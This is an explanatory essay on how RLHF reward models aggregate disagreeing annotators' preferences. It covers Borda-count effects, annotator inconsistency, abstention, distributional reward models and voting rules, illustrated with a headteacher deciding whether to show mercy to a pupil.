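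Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores. The gap would be the same whether every annotator wavered between S and M, or 55 firmly preferred S and 45 firmly preferred M.

### How consistent are annotators?

Annotators often judge the same pair of answers differently the second time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries, and ten of them judged 75 pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. The rate was 74 percent when they had first called an answer much better, and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better.

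Suppose each person has a settled favourite in every pair and picks it with the same probability each time. Agreement of 68 percent then implies a probability of 80 percent, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even a reward model that always predicted each person's favourite would match only 80 percent of their choices. The estimate is rough because it is based on ten people, and because they could also answer that the two options were about the same.

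Ratings from the same person also vary. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbots. In 20 percent of the pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings, "Hello" and an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, a difference that is hard to explain by that person's values.

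*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found a different pattern when annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators was low, at 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet when annotators rated a pair again after a long delay, their ratings never moved by more than one point. They seem to have disagreed mainly because each applied a steady standard of their own, although one point is a wide margin on a five-point scale, and they were judging similarity rather than preference.

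### The hidden election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what a reward model learns when developers pool choices from people who differ. They call anything that affects the choices but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". This includes the annotator's identity, as well as the unrecorded facts *U* and the noise *ε* from earlier sections. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on pooled choices ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule.

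An answer's Borda score is the sum of the shares of people who prefer it to each of the other answers. Suppose 55 percent of annotators rank the headteacher's answers S, M, H, and 45 percent rank them M, H, S.

| Answer | Preferred to S | Preferred to M | Preferred to H | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (strict) | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| M (merciful) | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| H (hedging) | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

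The merciful answer wins, although a majority prefers the strict answer to it. If the developer had left out the hedging answer, the strict answer would have won by 0.55 to 0.45, even with everyone's opinions of the strict and merciful answers unchanged.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the result. It assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often, that there are unlimited data, and that the model can give each answer any score. At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero. This means that, for each answer, the shares of comparisons the model predicts it will win against the other answers must add up to the same total as the actual shares. That total is the answer's Borda score. Raising the model's score for an answer raises all its predicted shares, so the model must give a higher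 score to an answer with a higher Borda score.

The individual predictions can still be wrong. With S fixed at 0, the best scores here are about 0.53 for M and −0.99 for H. With these scores, the model predicts that 63 percent of annotators prefer M to S, when 45 percent do, and that 82 percent prefer M to H, when all of them do. The two errors cancel because the predicted shares and the actual shares both add up to 1.45.

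Training can make the chatbot give one answer almost every time, even if that answer had only a modest lead. In the idealised version of RLHF that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the chatbot's original odds of giving one answer over another by *e* to the power of β times the gap in scores, where β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. If the chatbot originally gave the three answers equally often and β is 5, it will give the merciful one 93 percent of the time after training.

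### When Borda favours mercy

The merciful answer, M, won because the 55 percent who preferred S ranked M second. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours broadly acceptable answers and penalises divisive ones. If the 55 percent had ranked the answers S, H, M, the scores would be 1.10 for S, 1.00 for H and 0.90 for M, and the merciful answer would come last. Annotators who sincerely rank M second could produce the same result by falsely ranking H above it. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda gives people this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences.

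Near-copies of an answer can also change the winner, and language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer. If the original example also includes a clumsier wording of the strict answer, and everyone ranks it just below S, then S scores 2.10 and M scores 1.90, so S now wins. S gains a full point because everyone ranks it above the copy, while M gains only 0.45.

Some developers replace the annotators' choices on each pair with a single majority label before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. S beats both M and H by 55 to 45, so it would win with or without the hedging answer. Whether a chatbot recommends mercy to the headteacher can therefore depend on a data-processing step that looks technical.

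Comparisons also leave out how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay. Suppose each mention inconveniences 80 percent of users by one unit and benefits the other 20 percent by ten units. Mentioning the grants then produces an average net benefit of 1.2 units per user, but 80 percent of the comparisons favor leaving them out. Mercy is often similar, since it can matter enormously to a few people and slightly inconvenience many. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous.

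Whether pooling is harmful depends on whether the disagreement is random. They show that if the hidden context adds the same kind of random error to every answer, a Bradley–Terry model will normally rank answers by their average value.

### What forced choices conceal

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that ordinary preference data cannot settle this. They consider a question that many anonymous people answer once each, with no option to decline. Suppose half of the answers favour mercy. That result is compatible with three very different groups of annotators:

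- Everyone wavers, and would choose mercy half the time if asked repeatedly.
- Half the people always choose mercy and the other half always choose strictness.
- Nobody thinks either answer is better, and each person picks at random because the form requires a choice.

A developer should treat these groups differently. Averaging is reasonable for the first group, but it would override half the people in the second, and the third has no preference to learn. Collecting more answers of the same kind would only make the estimate of 50 percent more precise.

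Asking people the same question twice separates persistent disagreement between them from each person's wavering. Let a choice of mercy score +1 and strictness −1. Let *m* be one person's average score over many answers to the question, μ the average of *m* over everyone, and τ the variance of *m* between people. Then τ is 0 if everyone wavers with the same chance of choosing mercy, and 1 if half the people always choose mercy and half never do.

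If each choice is coded as +1 or −1, the product of two choices is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. If *D* is the probability of disagreement, the average product is (1 − *D*) − *D* = 1 − 2*D*, so *D* = (1 − average product)/2.

- For two different people, the choices are independent, so the average product is μ². They disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2.
- For one person asked twice, the average product is *m*², assuming that her second choice depends on her settled view and not on her memory of the first. Averaged over everyone, *m*² equals μ² + τ, by the definition of variance. People therefore disagree with themselves with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2.

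The rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with herself, is τ/2, half the persistent variance. Suppose half the annotators choose mercy 80 percent of the time and the other half choose it 20 percent of the time. Two different people disagree 50 percent of the time, and one person disagrees with herself 32 percent of the time. The gap is 0.18, so τ is 0.36.

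In the Houston bail study by Manchanda and colleagues, the corresponding rates for similar cases were about 45 and 24 percent. The 21-point gap would make τ about 0.42, and a little under half of the disagreement between magistrates would be persistent.

This is only an illustration, because similar cases are not identical, and the formula would count a magistrate's different decisions in them as inconsistency even when there were good reasons for the difference. Leaving out the unexplainable cases also makes magistrates look more consistent and τ look larger.

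Even a perfect estimate of τ would not show whether the disagreement deserves respect. Saravanan and colleagues say that persistent disagreement may reflect real differences in values or some irrelevant but stable influence. For example, both an annotator who is always lenient with bereaved pupils and one who is always harsher on pupils with foreign names contribute to τ.

### Can behaviour separate values from errors?

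A more general argument suggests that no amount of repetition would be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which represents what she values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes all her mistakes. An observer sees only the actions.

Imagine a judge who always spares carers in the morning and always imprisons them late in the afternoon. At least five descriptions fit her.

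| What she values | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Mercy for carers | Well in the morning, badly when tired |
| The same sentence for everyone | Well in the afternoon, too softly when fresh |
| Mercy in the morning and prison in the afternoon | Perfectly |
| The opposite of whatever she does | Wrongly every time |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |

All five predict the same decision in every case at every hour. Having her hear the cases again would confirm the pattern without showing which half of it is the mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner, since a planner may ignore the reward function and simply produce the behaviour.

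Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the values and the planner together. Any program that describes both can also compute the person's behaviour, and a few more instructions turn that behaviour into one of the absurd descriptions, such as "she values exactly what she does". So the absurd descriptions are always about as simple as the simplest possible description. Reversing the values and the planner together also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

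They argue that a sensible description is probably longer, since it has to specify which biases the person has and how strong each one is. This part is a conjecture, and the whole argument depends on writing the programs in a reasonable language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible description is a single symbol, but only by building that description into the language.

One reply is that people infer each other's values all the time and often agree. Most people would say that the judge in the table values mercy or equality, and almost nobody would say that she values the opposite of what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as a value and what counts as a mistake, and that a learning system needs those assumptions too. One such assumption is that tiredness is no reason to imprison someone. They hope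 that a few assumptions will be enough to infer the rest from data.

Another reply is to ask the judge whether she regrets the afternoon sentences. But her answer is also behaviour, and treating it as sincere and well informed is a further assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Asking still helps in practice, because the assumption that people can usually recognise their own mistakes is much easier to defend than most alternatives.

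The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people are noisily rational, which means that they usually choose the option they value more and make random mistakes, mostly when two options are close. If one annotator in twenty recommends mercy for a good reason that the others missed, the model treats her choice as a random mistake.

### Cleaning the data with repeated labels

Developers who ask annotators the same questions twice can discard the people who contradict themselves. This removes some noise, but it may also remove the more lenient raters. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. Dropping the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of the requests.

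The link may be partly mechanical, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has less room to contradict herself than someone who uses the middle of the scale. If so, filtering by consistency selects for severe raters as well as careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model, and they don't recommend discarding all unstable answers. They argue that answers still carry some information when people weigh real considerations differently on different days.

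Strength of preference is another common filter. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the pairs in which someone had called one answer much better, because people often reversed their slight preferences. Its reward model predicted 73 percent of the remaining choices. But a filter like this would also drop the choice of someone who leans only slightly towards excusing the bereaved pupil because she takes the rule seriously too.

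Researchers can instead repeat a small set of questions to measure τ, and keep everyone's answers. If a hundred people answer an evenly divided question twice, the standard error of τ is at most about 0.1, which is small enough to tell whether people hold firm opposing views or generally waver.

### Letting annotators decline to choose

A forced choice between S and M makes it hard for annotators to express the view that the headteacher may excuse the pupil but doesn't have to, since on that view neither answer is better. Saravanan and colleagues prove that an option to abstain reveals how many people are in this position, and that abstention and repetition together reveal all three of their quantities: the average preference, τ, and the share of people with no preference either way. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants could call two answers about the same, and did so in 148 of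 821 judgments.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) went further and replaced comparisons with a separate judgment of each answer. For each of 107 prompts, three of the 20 Malaysian participants marked three answers as acceptable or unacceptable. At least two answers had majority support for 79 percent of the prompts, so a system that kept only the winning answer would have discarded another that most judges accepted.

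That percentage is weaker evidence of shared opinion than it looks. Participants accepted 65 percent of the answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two majority-supported answers. A firmer finding is that participants accepted nearly two out of three answers on average when they were allowed to. Their written explanations also gave coherent local reasons for some of the discarded answers.

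Acceptability ratings could show that mercy is permitted, because annotators can rate both S and M acceptable. But the chatbot can't learn from those ratings which one to recommend. It could present both to the headteacher, who knows the pupil, but if an annotator abstained from every hard question, the chatbot would have little else to offer.

### Scores that keep the spread

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data from annotators with different instructions, some to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on this data scored the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Ranking answers by the low end of a distributional model's range reduced this to 13 percent, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

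Whether such caution favors mercy again depends on how mercy's opponents rank it. Suppose an answer gets 1 point from people who rank it first, half a point from those who rank it second and 0 from those who rank it last, and the cautious model picks the answer whose lowest score from either camp is highest. With the original rankings, M's lowest score is half a point while S's and H's are 0, so the model picks M. But if the 55 percent rank M last, the hedging answer, H, is the only one that nobody ranks last, so the model picks it and the headteacher gets no advice.

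These models also have trouble measuring the spread. Fang and colleagues show that comparisons can't determine it, because doubling every average score and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They therefore add two labels to each answer, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for a high threshold. With these labels, their reward model outperformed others on four datasets in which people or AI judges often disagreed. However, the labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, which could introduce biases. The method also assumes that opinions of an answer follow a bell curve. If half the annotators love the merciful answer and half hate it, the curve will peak at a lukewarm opinion that none of them holds.

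### Personal models and open votes

Developers can also train a separate reward model for each annotator. This preserves a merciful person's views in full, and a chatbot that adapts to its user could give her merciful advice. But the person who needs mercy is often someone other than the user. A headteacher with a strict personal model would receive strict advice, so how a pupil is treated would depend on which headteacher he had, much as a defendant's treatment depends on the judge.

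*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) combines personal reward models with a vote. Each annotator's model is a weighted mixture of a few shared components, so a developer can model a new person from a few comparisons. A jury of these models ranks several candidate answers, and an explicit voting rule picks the winner. When values change, the developer adds new jurors without retraining everything. The shared components stay fixed, though, so a ground for mercy that none of them captures would be missing from the new jurors too.

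Freedman tested the system with simulated annotators who had 16th-, 20th- and 21st-century values, and found that both the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could substantially change the outcome. The table below shows how much the voting rule matters for the headteacher's question. The middle column uses the original rankings. In the last column, 40 percent rank the answers S, M, H; 35 percent rank them H, M, S; and 25 percent rank them M, H, S.

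| Voting rule | Winner with two camps | Winner with three camps |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality: most first places | S | S |
| Instant runoff: eliminate the answer with fewest first places and transfer its votes | S | H |
| Copeland: most majority contests won | S | M |
| Borda | M | M |

With three camps, majorities prefer the merciful answer to each of the others, but instant runoff eliminates it first because few people rank it top. Freedman mainly uses instant runoff because near-copies of an answer don't affect it, which is an advantage with language models. A developer who expects many people to rank the merciful answer second has a reason to prefer Copeland or Borda. The result also depends on whether the jury votes on whole answers or on the separate grounds for them, as in the doctrinal paradox.

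An open vote at least lets people see and dispute the rule for combining judgments, which ordinary RLHF applies implicitly. But an open vote doesn't settle who should sit on the jury. If a tenth of the annotators are consistently harsher on pupils with foreign names, their personal models will copy the prejudice, and a representative jury will give it a tenth of the votes. A developer could find these jurors by changing only the pupil's name and checking whose rankings change.
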